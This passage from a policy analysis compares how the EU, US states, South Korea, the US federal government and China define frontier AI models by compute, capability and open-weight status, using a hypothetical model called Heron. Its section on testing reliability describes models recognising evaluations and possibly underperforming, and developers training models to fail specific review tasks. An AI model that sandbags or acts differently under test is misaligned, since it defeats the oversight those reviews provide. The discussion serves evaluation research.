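Earlier bills measured size by the cost of compute. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, according to another California State Assembly analysis. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original RAISE bill, used the same two thresholds to define a frontier model, and counted a developer as large once it had spent over $100 million on compute for such models. The amendment replaced the spending threshold with the revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

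Whether a model meets a cost threshold depends on the hourly price of chips. All of Heron's training would take about 57 million chip-hours under the Commission's assumptions about the H100. That would cost $113 million at $2 an hour, which is above the $100 million threshold, but only $85 million at $1.50 an hour, which is below it.

### Where compute and capability come apart

Training compute is useful for defining the frontier only if models trained with more of it are generally more capable, and several techniques weaken that link. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model gains much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the training compute.

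A smaller version of Heron with 50 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would take 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below even the EU's threshold of 10^25. The Commission also counts the compute used to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the larger model that generates it. Generating each token takes about two operations per active parameter of the larger model. If Heron generated all 15 trillion tokens, this would add 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and push the smaller model over the EU's threshold. If Heron generated only one trillion, the total would be about half the threshold.

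The original RAISE bill covered any model that a developer distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. The small Heron would cost almost exactly that at $2 per chip-hour. The amended act has no such clause, so neither New York nor California will count a distilled model as a frontier model unless it passes 10^26 operations by itself.

Better training methods have a similar effect on every model. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halved each year, a 2026 model trained with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP would match a 2024 model trained with 10^26. The two would be equally dangerous, but only the 2024 model would be a frontier model under California law. DeepSeek's V3 was an early example, with training compute of about a third of the EU's threshold. It is the base of R1, which many people in early 2025 compared with OpenAI's best models.

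Reinforcement learning makes training compute harder to count. The formula assumes that the developer trains on every token once, but here the model may generate many attempts for each useful one. If the developer trains on one attempt in ten, then for each token it keeps, generating ten tokens takes 20 operations per parameter and training on one takes six. The total is 26, where the formula gives 6, so a developer that applied the formula only to the tokens it kept would report less than a quarter of the real total. Reinforcement learning can also concentrate its gains in a few skills, such as programming, so a modest increase in compute could greatly increase the model's ability to attack computer networks.

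None of the four laws counts the compute a model uses after training, when it answers requests. Many current models can work on a problem for longer before answering, and a developer can run several copies at once and pick the best result. Both methods make the same model more capable without adding to its training compute. The Commission can consider this only indirectly. If a developer contests the presumption, the Commission advises the developer to describe the tools the model is expected to use and how much text the model can handle at once.

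Fixed thresholds also cover a growing number of ordinary models as chips improve and budgets grow. The Commission estimates that the EU's lower threshold, 10^23, is typical for a model with about one billion parameters, and Heron has 400 times as many active parameters. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the coming months. A class meant for the most advanced models would then include many that are well behind them. The number above 10^26 must be smaller, but developers of closed models seldom publish the figures needed for an exact count.

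*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, calls Korea's compute threshold blunt and argues for oversight based on performance. This criticism applies more strongly to California, where compute is the only measure of the model itself, than to Korea, where a model must also be state of the art to qualify.

### Checking a closed developer's figure

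Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters, but the file doesn't include the number of training tokens, so outsiders must rely on the developer for that part of the compute formula. For a closed model, both numbers are private.

Outsiders can try the chip method. Suppose an analyst concludes from satellite images, purchase records and press reports that Heron's developer used between 15,000 and 25,000 H100 chips for 60 to 110 days, at 30% to 50% of their peak speed. These ranges are fairly narrow for an outsider's estimate, but together they imply a total between 2.3 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The analyst can be confident that Heron passes the EU's threshold but can't tell whether it passes California's.

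The EU requires developers to report their training compute and explain how they calculated it. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model anyway and impose a fine. California's SB 53 requires a report on each new model, but the report need not state the model's training compute. A company with a closed model near 10^26 operations therefore makes the first judgement about whether it is covered, and the public has little information to check that judgement against. New York will require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement and will publish a list of those that have, so outsiders will at least see which companies accept that they are covered.

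### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these criticisms but reply that a threshold only needs to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Capability tests are slow and expensive, so a regulator can't run them on hundreds of models, whereas a developer can calculate training compute in an afternoon. A threshold also gives small companies certainty, since a firm that trains with 10^22 FLOP knows it is far from the frontier.

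This defence is strongest where a second step can correct the first. In the EU, a developer whose model passes 10^25 but lags behind the leaders can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a distilled model that falls below the threshold. The Commission considers how far a model exceeds 10^25, so a developer at 1.2 × 10^25 should have a better case than Heron's. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, was among the experts who in 2025 supported revising the threshold and providing a way to rebut it. Erben and colleagues propose that regulators and expert groups review the threshold regularly to keep it current as the technology changes.

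SB 53 is much harder to correct. No agency can extend it to a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations or exempt a harmless one above that threshold. An earlier draft would have let the state's Attorney General adjust the definitions by regulation, but legislators removed that power. The Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and send recommendations to the Legislature, which would have to pass a new law to change them. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold is simple and lets developers know in advance if they are covered, but it is hard for outsiders to verify, at least for closed models. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, the day New York's law, which uses the same threshold, takes effect.

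## Defining the frontier by capability

A government can define frontier models by what they can do instead of by how much computation was used to train them. Officials test a model on a set of tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and treat it as a frontier model if it does well enough. This approach can include a small distilled model that falls below a compute threshold, and it can exclude a huge model whose training went badly. The US framework relies on capability, and the EU uses it alongside compute. Officials still have to decide how well a model must perform to qualify, and they need tests that measure the right capabilities.

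### The best model, models near the best, or models above a fixed score

Suppose five models take the same cyber test, marked out of 100. Three are closed: A scores 92, B scores 90 and D scores 81. Two are open: C scores 88 and E scores 70. The government exempts open models, so its rule can cover only A, B and D. How many of those three it covers depends on what officials mean by a phrase such as "state of the art".

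If "frontier" means only the best model, the rule covers A. If it means any model within five points of the best, the cut-off is 87, and the rule covers A and B. C also scores above 87 but is exempt. If "frontier" means any model that scores at least 80, the rule covers A, B and D.

Another company then releases F, a closed model that scores 98. The cut-off for the five-point rule rises to 93, so A and B drop out, although their ability to break into computers has not changed. The fixed bar of 80 still covers A and B, along with F.

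Now suppose that F is open. F is exempt, but a rule that compares models with the best one still uses F as the standard. A is six points behind F, so the rule covers no model. Officials can avoid this by leaving open models out of the comparison, which makes A the leader again.

| Situation | Best model only | Within 5 points of the best | Score of at least 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five models | A | A, B | A, B, D |
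| Closed model F scores 98 | F | F | A, B, D, F |
| Open model F scores 98 and counts in the comparison | None | None | A, B, D |
| Open model F scores 98 but doesn't count in the comparison | A | A, B | A, B, D |

If officials review each model only once, before release, it matters little that A and B drop out, because both have already been tested. But if, a month after F's launch, a company finishes a closed model that scores 92, the five-point rule gives officials no reason to test it, even though they tested A, which had the same score. The rule also gives developers a reason to wait, since B's developer could have avoided the review by delaying its launch until after F's.

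Comparing models with each other can still be justified. Once attackers can use F, a new model that scores 92 adds little to what they can already do, and officials with few staff can concentrate on capabilities that nobody has seen before. A fixed bar would eventually cover most new models, as compute thresholds do. But this argument assumes that attackers can use F. If F's developer blocks hacking requests well and the new model's developer doesn't, a criminal may find the weaker model more useful.

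### "State of the art" in the US framework

Axios's sources said that the US framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk", so officials could be applying any of these rules. Ramkumar's sources thought that Meta and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, might not have to submit their models, unlike OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The likely reason is that Meta and SpaceX trail the leaders. If officials want only the best model, neither company has one to submit. If they want every model near the best, whether either company's models qualify depends on a margin that nobody has published. If they set a fixed threshold, both companies will probably reach it eventually. The Center for American Progress has the same difficulty with the term "frontier", which it calls "a moving relative benchmark". It defines frontier models as those that match or exceed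 today's most advanced ones and gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a clear lead, yet it also lists Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft as developers of frontier models.

A rule that covered only the best model would fit badly with the order's history. The Center for American Progress traces the order to Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability became public in April 2026. On April 30, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for another developer's model, which scored 71.4% on expert-level cyber tasks against 68.6% for Mythos, according to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026). Under such a rule, Mythos would have stopped counting as state of the art, even though the two scores were comparable for practical purposes. A rule that also covered models within five points of the best score would have included both.

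Rankings also depend on the mix of tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including cybersecurity, biology and chip design, but finds it bad at software engineering. Another model could well rank first on a benchmark made up mostly of programming tasks. Officials reduce this problem if they look only at hacking, as Ramkumar's sources describe, but they still have to choose which hacking tasks to use.

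"National security risk" could work more like a fixed threshold, because a model can be dangerous whatever its rivals score. But a model reportedly has to be both a national security risk and state of the art, so after F's launch, A could fall outside the framework and still be a risk. It is also uncertain which dangers count. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a set of think tank comments, their colleague Theo Bearman recommends that officials also consider chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and a model's ability to do AI research by itself.

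### What a classified benchmark gains and costs

Because the order's benchmark is classified, developers can't easily train against it. Public test tasks and their solutions spread across the internet and end up in training data, so a model may do well from memory. A developer that wanted to avoid review could also train its model to fail those particular tasks while keeping the rest of its hacking skill intact. Secrecy makes both harder, and it lets officials use tasks that would help attackers if they were public.

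Developers can't check their own models against a classified benchmark and threshold. Heron's developer could run every public cyber benchmark and still not know whether Heron was over the threshold until officials told it. Theresa Payton, chief information officer in the Bush administration, told the Daily Signal that nobody has a great understanding of what will put a model "in the penalty box". McDermott advises developers to monitor the benchmark and threshold, which is difficult while both are classified, and warns that the criteria may affect how companies compete. A company that knows roughly where the threshold is can plan its launch, while others have to ask officials early or allow a month for a review that may never happen.

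*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) argues that officials could reduce this uncertainty without publishing the test. US export controls have long used published figures, such as the length of an encryption key in bits, so that companies could work out their obligations while the government kept its assessment methods secret. For AI, officials could publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, or a rough screen based on compute or capability, and keep the detailed tests classified. De Mooy's standard is that a developer should be able to predict before a training run ends whether its model will face review. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, similarly wrote in the Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but that he saw none for hiding how the programme works.

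Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order as letting the NSA director both set the standard and apply it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and those run by MITRE, act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from developers. Government agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision. Bearman also wants a role for outside evaluators, partly because he doubts that government testers can keep up with the number of new models.

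Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, guessed that officials were classifying the process to hide their failure to agree on a better threshold than 10^26 operations, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*. Later press reports of a test based on hacking benchmarks count against his guess. But if he was right, the US capability threshold would be another compute threshold.

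### Designation by capability in the European Union

The EU's public definition is imprecise. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111*. Taken literally, this nearly limits the category to the single best model, since a model slightly behind the leader doesn't match it. But the plural "models" leaves room for a leading group, and the Commission has wide discretion over its size. The standard is deliberately broad because the Commission expects it to change, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

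Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model below the compute threshold still belongs to the systemic-risk class if benchmarks or other technical tools show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can designate other models on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a copy of the Act's list, include the number of parameters, training data, compute, and input and output types. Recital 111 also mentions the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission could therefore consider designating D, despite its score of 81, if thousands of businesses relied on it. The reported US definition has no provision for considering a model's reach.

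A designated model also doesn't lose that status automatically when a better one appears. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, its developer can ask for a reassessment no sooner than six months after the decision, and must give objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission had designated A before F's launch, A's developer could argue that its model no longer matched the most advanced ones, but its duties would continue unless the Commission agreed. The Commission must also publish and update a list of the models in this class, while protecting trade secrets.

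These powers have had little time to produce results. The EU's scientific panel dates from June 2026. When its members met on November 23, they were still deciding the scope of their first work on evaluations and cyber risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

### Thresholds in companies' own safety policies

Many developers set their own capability thresholds, usually by describing a harm they want to prevent. Amazon's critical threshold for hacking is the ability to help a non-expert find and exploit high-value vulnerabilities beyond what public tools and research already allow, according to *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) considers the dangers of a severe attack on critical infrastructure and of a broader shift in the balance between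 attackers and defenders.

Thresholds like these don't depend on a model's rank, so any number of companies could cross Amazon's. But the threshold can still move, because it compares a model with tools the public already has. Those tools include open-weight models, which are getting better at hacking, so a model that would have crossed the threshold in 2025 might not cross it in 2027. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) makes a similar comparison, rating a coding model's cyber risk as moderate because the model performs no better than other open-source ones.

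Companies also have to decide which test results amount to the harm they have described. For Nova 2.0 Lite, Amazon ran automated benchmarks and had expert red teams attack the model in realistic settings to find weaknesses. This gives a fuller picture than a single score, but Amazon is judging its own product. The US government's classified threshold removes that conflict of interest.

### How reliably the tests measure hacking skill

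Most cyber tests are either capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a prepared system and retrieve hidden text, or cyber ranges, simulated networks that it must attack in many steps. Some of these tests are now too easy for the strongest models. AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed nearly all of the longest tasks in its suite of narrow cyber tests, which has no task longer than 12 hours. If A and F both scored 99 on such a test, officials could not tell from the scores that F was far more capable, and a five-point rule would cover most of the market.

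Scores also depend on how much computing testers allow. They usually cap the number of tokens a model can use on a task, and until late 2025 extra tokens rarely helped. Since then, AISI and the security company Irregular have found that recent models can make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger. The cap matters most for hard tasks. An AI agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a human expert an hour, and billions on one that takes a week, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*.

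AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Each time the compute budget was multiplied by a given factor, performance rose by roughly the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. A hypothetical model that scores 76 with 2.5 million tokens and gains four points for every tenfold increase would miss a threshold of 80 at that budget but reach it with 25 million tokens. A threshold therefore means little without a stated budget, and a government-backed attacker may use far more compute than the testers did. AISI recommends reading any estimate of a model's cyber risk alongside the compute budget used, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

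The tools around a model can matter as much as the budget. Testers connect a model to a scaffold, or harness, which is software that lets it run commands, keep notes and check its work. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* reports that a model with an elaborate scaffold found all nine target bugs, while the same model working autonomously could not recover them. The scaffold took months and considerable expertise to design, which could limit how many attackers can build one. But the paper argues that the attackers governments worry about most, such as state-aligned groups and organised criminals, have that expertise, and that anyone can use a scaffold once it is published. Meta and the developer of Beam acknowledge that better tools might have raised their models' results.

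A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. De Mooy wants governments to assess both the model and the whole system around it, including the tools and data it can reach. Whole systems would be harder to assess before release, because customers may build the most capable one months later.

Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Real operations have less clearly defined goals than capture-the-flag challenges, and real networks have people defending them. AISI acknowledges that its ranges lack some security features. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) aims for greater realism, with 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications and eight simulated company networks containing 156 machines. It tests six AI systems with matched prompts and budgets, which makes the scores easier to compare.

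Governments don't always have comparable scores. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart compared Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, with leading closed models. The testers switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, and K3's overall score came from a single benchmark, so it had a wide margin of error, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). If C's score of 88 in the invented example could be off by six points either way, C might be ahead of A or barely ahead of D. Under a rule that compares models with the best, such an error could change which closed models the government reviews.

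A model may also recognise that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models could separate test prompts from ordinary ones. It scored above 0.7 for every model, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Recognising a test can distort results in either direction, according to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), because a model may behave well because it is under test, or badly because its actions in a simulation have no consequences. One outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

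Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change the result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same when they say they are being tested. Much of this research is about how models choose to behave, whereas a cyber benchmark measures what they can do. To get a misleadingly low score, a model would have to recognise the test and then hold back.

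Testers have at least one way to check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave this way, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. Anyone can try this method on an open-weight model, but testers of a closed model need the developer to give them access to its internal workings. The White House order provides for government "access" to covered models but doesn't specify whether that includes their internal workings.

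## How rules separate open-weight from closed models

Publishing a model's weights does not change its training compute or its score on a hacking test, so governments that want to treat open and closed models differently need a separate criterion for openness. The EU has the most detailed one. American officials have used two looser ones, "widely available" weights and "published" technology, and a model can meet one of these criteria but not another.

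### The EU's test

Article 53(2) of the AI Act lifts some duties from developers that release a model under a "free and open-source licence". The European Commission's guidelines (2025) set conditions on the licence, payment and what the developer publishes.

A licence counts as free and open-source only if it lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, as Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* explains. A licence fails if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a further licence once a product exceeds a certain number of users. A developer can still ask for credit, require altered versions to carry the same terms, and check the identity of people who download the model. It can also forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the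 restriction is proportionate and doesn't unfairly target particular groups.

The developer must not charge for the model, and the Commission defines charging broadly. It includes, for example, mandatory support contracts, a licence that is free for universities but not for businesses, and advertisements on the only website that offers the model. Collecting users' personal data also counts, unless the developer does so strictly for security and makes no commercial gain. The developer may still sell optional extras, such as support or a premium version with more features.

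The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture (how its calculations fit together) and use, including its capabilities and limitations. The developer does not have to publish the training data or training code, so a model can be open-source under the AI Act without meeting the Open Source Initiative's stricter definition.

### "Widely available" and "published"

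The phrase "widely available" comes from President Biden's revoked Executive Order 14110. The order gave one example, weights posted publicly on the internet, and set no conditions on licences or payment. Developers had to report on models above the compute threshold whether or not they planned to publish the weights.

The order also called for a study of models with widely available weights, which NTIA published in July 2024. NTIA recommended that the government encourage audits of the most capable models and, where it had the authority, require them. It also observed that closed models were a good guide to what open-weight models might later be able to do, so officials could test closed models to get early warning about open ones.

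"Published" is a much older term in export law. Under section 734.7(a) of the Export Administration Regulations, technology is published once the public can obtain it, for instance from an open website, and pass it on without restriction. The regulations then no longer apply to it, so anyone can send it to any country. Technology that people must pay for can still count as published, for instance if it is available through a subscription that anyone can buy.

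Suppose a developer lets anyone download a model's weights, under a licence that forbids commercial use but allows sharing. The weights are widely available, and they probably also count as published under export law, since the licence restricts how people use the file and not whether they can share it. But the model is not open-source under the AI Act. If the licence instead allowed every use but forbade sharing, the weights would still be widely available, but it would be doubtful whether they counted as published.

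### What open status changes

In the EU, developers of open-source models don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or supply documentation to companies that build on their models. Those based outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. All of them must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because an open licence reveals little about either.

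The exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk. Suppose Heron's developer publishes the smaller version, trained with 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, under a qualifying licence. As long as little of the smaller model's training text came from Heron, the model stays below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the developer gets the exemptions. The developer would get none of them for publishing Heron itself under the same licence. The exemptions are therefore useful mainly to developers of mid-sized models. A developer whose model is above the threshold could get them only by persuading the Commission that the model is not among the most advanced.

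California's SB 53 makes no exemption for open-weight models. Its definition of a frontier model doesn't mention openness, and a developer "deploys" a model by making it available for others to use, modify or copy. Publishing the weights therefore triggers the same report as opening a paid service. But large developers must describe how they protect unreleased weights against theft and tampering, so the large developer of a closed model has this duty for as long as it keeps the weights private.

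New York's amended RAISE Act has no open-weight exemption either, and South Korea's AI Basic Act doesn't appear to have one. The Korean act's general exclusion covers AI that serves only national defence or security, so an open-weight model that met the compute and state-of-the-art criteria would presumably have the same safety duties as a closed one.

### China's draft export controls

China proposed new export controls on October 16, 2026. They distinguish between public and private technology in a similar way to American export law, though they are not a safety framework. According to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), the Financial Times reported in July that the commerce ministry was consulting major AI and chip companies about such controls.

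A draft would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the government would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. The ban would also cover AI agents that serve defence, core government work or key information infrastructure. Companies could still export technologies on the restricted list if they followed the rules.

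The controls would apply when a company deploys overseas a model containing restricted technology, but not when foreign customers use the model through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). If a company in Hangzhou had made Heron using restricted technology, the controls would not apply to a bank in Singapore sending requests to the company's servers in China, but the company would need permission to install the weights on the bank's own machines.

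Technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. These provisions are consistent if the exemption begins only after publication. A developer about to publish a model containing restricted technology would then still need a licence, but could get one more easily. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) cites officials and experts who said that the country remained committed to "high-level openness", by which they meant openness to trade, not published weights. The catalogue is a draft, but EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that exporters have had to register some transfers in advance since October 16.

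The table compares these rules with the reported US framework and the US diffusion rule, a January 2025 export control that used the "published" test.

| Rule | Closed models | Open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | All the general duties | Three duties fewer, if they pass the open-source test | European Commission |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | All the general duties and the systemic-risk duties | Same as closed | European Commission |
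| California SB 53 | Covered above the thresholds | Same as closed | AGORA |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Covered above the thresholds | Same as closed | New York State Senate |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Covered if they meet the criteria | Apparently the same as closed | Text of the act |
| Executive Order 14110, revoked | Reports to the government | Same reports, plus a study of the risks and benefits | Text of the order; NTIA |
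| US diffusion rule, not enforced | Licence to export the most advanced weights | Free once published | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| US framework, August 2026 | Voluntary review if state of the art and a national security risk | Left out | Axios |
| China's draft export controls | Controls on overseas deployment of restricted technology, but not on API access | Public technology exempt; simplified licensing for open-source exports | AsiaOne |

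### The diffusion rule of January 2025

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) is the clearest American precedent for covering only closed models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued it in the last week of the Biden administration. Most of the rule is about advanced chips, but it also created the first US export control on model weights. A company needed a licence to send a closed model's weights to any other country if training had used at least 10^26 operations.

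Officials would presume approval of licence applications to send weights to 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and denial for everywhere else. Companies headquartered in the United States or one of the partners often would not need a licence. They could also store weights in most other countries if they met security conditions, but not in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The bureau was this strict because a thief needs to copy the weights only once, and a terrorist group that obtained them could keep the model's abilities permanently.

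The rule controlled the location of a model's weights but not who used the model. Heron, at about 1.01 × 10^26 operations, would have been just above the threshold. Its developer could have sold API access to a Brazilian bank without a licence, but probably could not have got a licence to install the weights on the bank's own servers. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) notes that the rule also claimed jurisdiction over closed models that foreign companies trained on chips made with American technology. The law firm expected few closed models to fall outside that claim, but doubted that the bureau could enforce it abroad.

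The developer could avoid all of this by publishing the weights. The White House said in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the rule did not "in any way inhibit" publication. The bureau judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for the time being. When it issued the rule, it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

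#### A threshold that rose with the best open model

The bureau also wanted to exempt closed models that were no better than open-weight models, since a hostile government would have no reason to steal them. It tied the compute threshold to the most advanced open-weight model. Officials would estimate how many operations a developer using the most efficient published training methods would need to match that model on widely used benchmarks. A closed model trained with fewer operations than that was exempt, even if its training had used more than 10^26 operations.

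If the best open model would take 2 × 10^26 operations to match, the effective threshold rises from 10^26 to 2 × 10^26, and Heron's developer no longer needs a licence. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* says the rule let the scale "float upwards". The open model could come from any country, so a Chinese developer could have loosened the American control by releasing a strong enough model. An exporter could classify its own model using official guidance or ask the bureau to classify it, though the law firm suggested that self-classification might be difficult.

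The threshold could rise but not fall, to give exporters certainty. If better methods later halved the compute needed to match the best open model, the figure would stay at 2 × 10^26 operations. A developer could then use those methods to train a closed model with 1.9 × 10^26 operations that was far better than any open one, and export it freely. The bureau's introduction to the rule described the exemption as covering models "less powerful" than the best open model, but the binding text bases the comparison on compute.

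#### Models built from other models

The rule also covered closed models built on open ones. A developer could train published weights further in private and still export the result freely, as long as the additional training used no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the number needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. The rule's introduction gives the fixed figure as 2 × 10^25, apparently by mistake.

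Suppose a company starts with an open model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and trains it further with 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, above the basic threshold, but the company can export its closed version without a licence because the added training is within the limit. If it adds 3 × 10^25 instead, it needs a licence, unless open models have improved enough to raise the threshold or the limit.

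Developers faced stricter rules when they distilled from a closed model. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data from another model, the developer had to count the operations that generated the data. If the other model's weights were private, the developer also had to count all the operations used to train that model. If Heron is closed and writes all the training text for its smaller version, the smaller model's total is about 1.17 × 10^26, and exporting its weights requires a licence. If Heron's weights were public, the total would be about 1.7 × 10^25, and the developer could export the smaller model freely.

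#### Withdrawal and value as a precedent

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the diffusion rule. On May 13, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office. News reports and officials often say, incorrectly by GAO's account, that the department rescinded the rule that day. In February 2026, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent the White House a final rule to rescind parts of the diffusion rule, then withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The diffusion rule therefore seems to have remained in the regulations, and the law firm Pillsbury says companies have to make risk-based decisions about compliance.

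Like the diffusion rule, the August 2026 framework covers only closed models, but there is no public account of its drafters relying on that rule. The bureau published its definitions and reasons for the earlier rule, but Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the White House has not commented on why it left out open-weight models.

The diffusion rule is a precedent for defining and exempting published weights, but it doesn't show that a testing programme has to exempt them. An export control restricts transfers, which is no longer possible once anyone in the world can download a model. A pre-release review takes place before that point, so it could include future open-weight models.

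### Weights under a restrictive licence

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users must ask Meta for a separate licence. The Commission lists this kind of term among those that disqualify a licence. Meta therefore has the same duties in the EU for Llama as the developer of a closed model. A licence that forbade only the design of biological weapons would probably qualify, because that is a proportionate safety restriction.

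The US framework seems more generous. Reuters named Llama among the systems the government will not test, which suggests that a model with a restrictive licence can still be exempt. But the press accounts use "open", "open-weight" and "open-source" interchangeably, and none explains how much access a developer must give to qualify. A developer might give the weights only to universities that apply for them, or publish an older version and keep the latest one private. Either developer could call itself open, and nobody outside the White House meetings could say whether officials would agree.

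### An open model sold as a hosted service

Many developers publish a model's weights and also sell access to a copy on their own servers. The Commission lets them keep the exemptions as long as the paid service is optional and people can still get and use the model freely. A developer loses the exemptions if people can use the model only through the developer's own paid or advertising-funded website. When another company hosts the weights in an online repository, the original developer must still meet the duties that apply to the model.

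The rules are less clear when a developer's hosted model is better than its public one. The Commission allows premium versions with advanced features, but it also treats everything a developer builds on one large training run as the same model. A developer that trains the hosted version further and keeps the new weights private has therefore published only some of the model's weights, and the guidelines don't settle whether it keeps the exemptions. It would be safer to host the public weights and charge for faster service or extra tools.

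What the US framework exempts depends on whether officials assess a model's weights or the whole service. If they assess the weights, a hosted copy of a public model is exempt. If they assess the whole service, a developer's model could be exempt while a product that combines it with private hacking tools is covered. The sources who spoke to Axios didn't say which approach officials take.

### A closed product on an open base

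A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model and sells the result as a closed service usually has no duties as a model provider in the EU, because few modifications use a third of the original training compute, the Commission's indicator for when those duties apply. For the smaller Heron, a third is 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that uses 10^23 FLOP to adapt it to legal work stays well below that, though it may have duties as the provider of an AI system. The permissive licence also lets the company keep its version private.

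If the company uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP, it becomes the provider of a new model and gets no open-source exemption, because it kept the weights private. It needs to document only the changes it made. If the base was a model with systemic risk and the company's modification passes the indicator, the new model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the company must notify the Commission.

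No comparable figure is known for the US framework. If a company trains an open model into a state-of-the-art hacking system and keeps the new weights private, the result would ordinarily be called a closed model. But the company could cite the reported clause on released open models and argue that its product is just an improved version of one. That argument would be stronger if the company had added only instructions and tools, without changing the weights.

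### A closed model with a promise of later release

Suppose Heron's developer opens its service on April 12 and promises to publish the weights in October. Under the AI Act, a developer places a model on the market when it first offers the model there, including through an API. Its duties therefore start in April, and under the guidelines a promise to publish the weights does not qualify it for the exemptions. Once it published the weights under a suitable licence, the developer could claim the exemptions if the model were below the systemic-risk threshold, but Heron is far above it.

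American export law also depends on whether the weights have been published. The diffusion rule would have required a licence to send the weights to a bank in Brazil while they were private, but the developer could have avoided that requirement by posting them online for everyone.

The reports don't make clear whether the US framework accepts such a promise. If it does, a developer could skip the review by announcing an open release and later changing its mind. To prevent this, officials could accept only a firm date, or ask for the model if the date passes, but by then the public would already be using it. If a promise is not enough, the government would review this model before its April launch but exempt an identical one released openly on the first day.

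### Leaked weights
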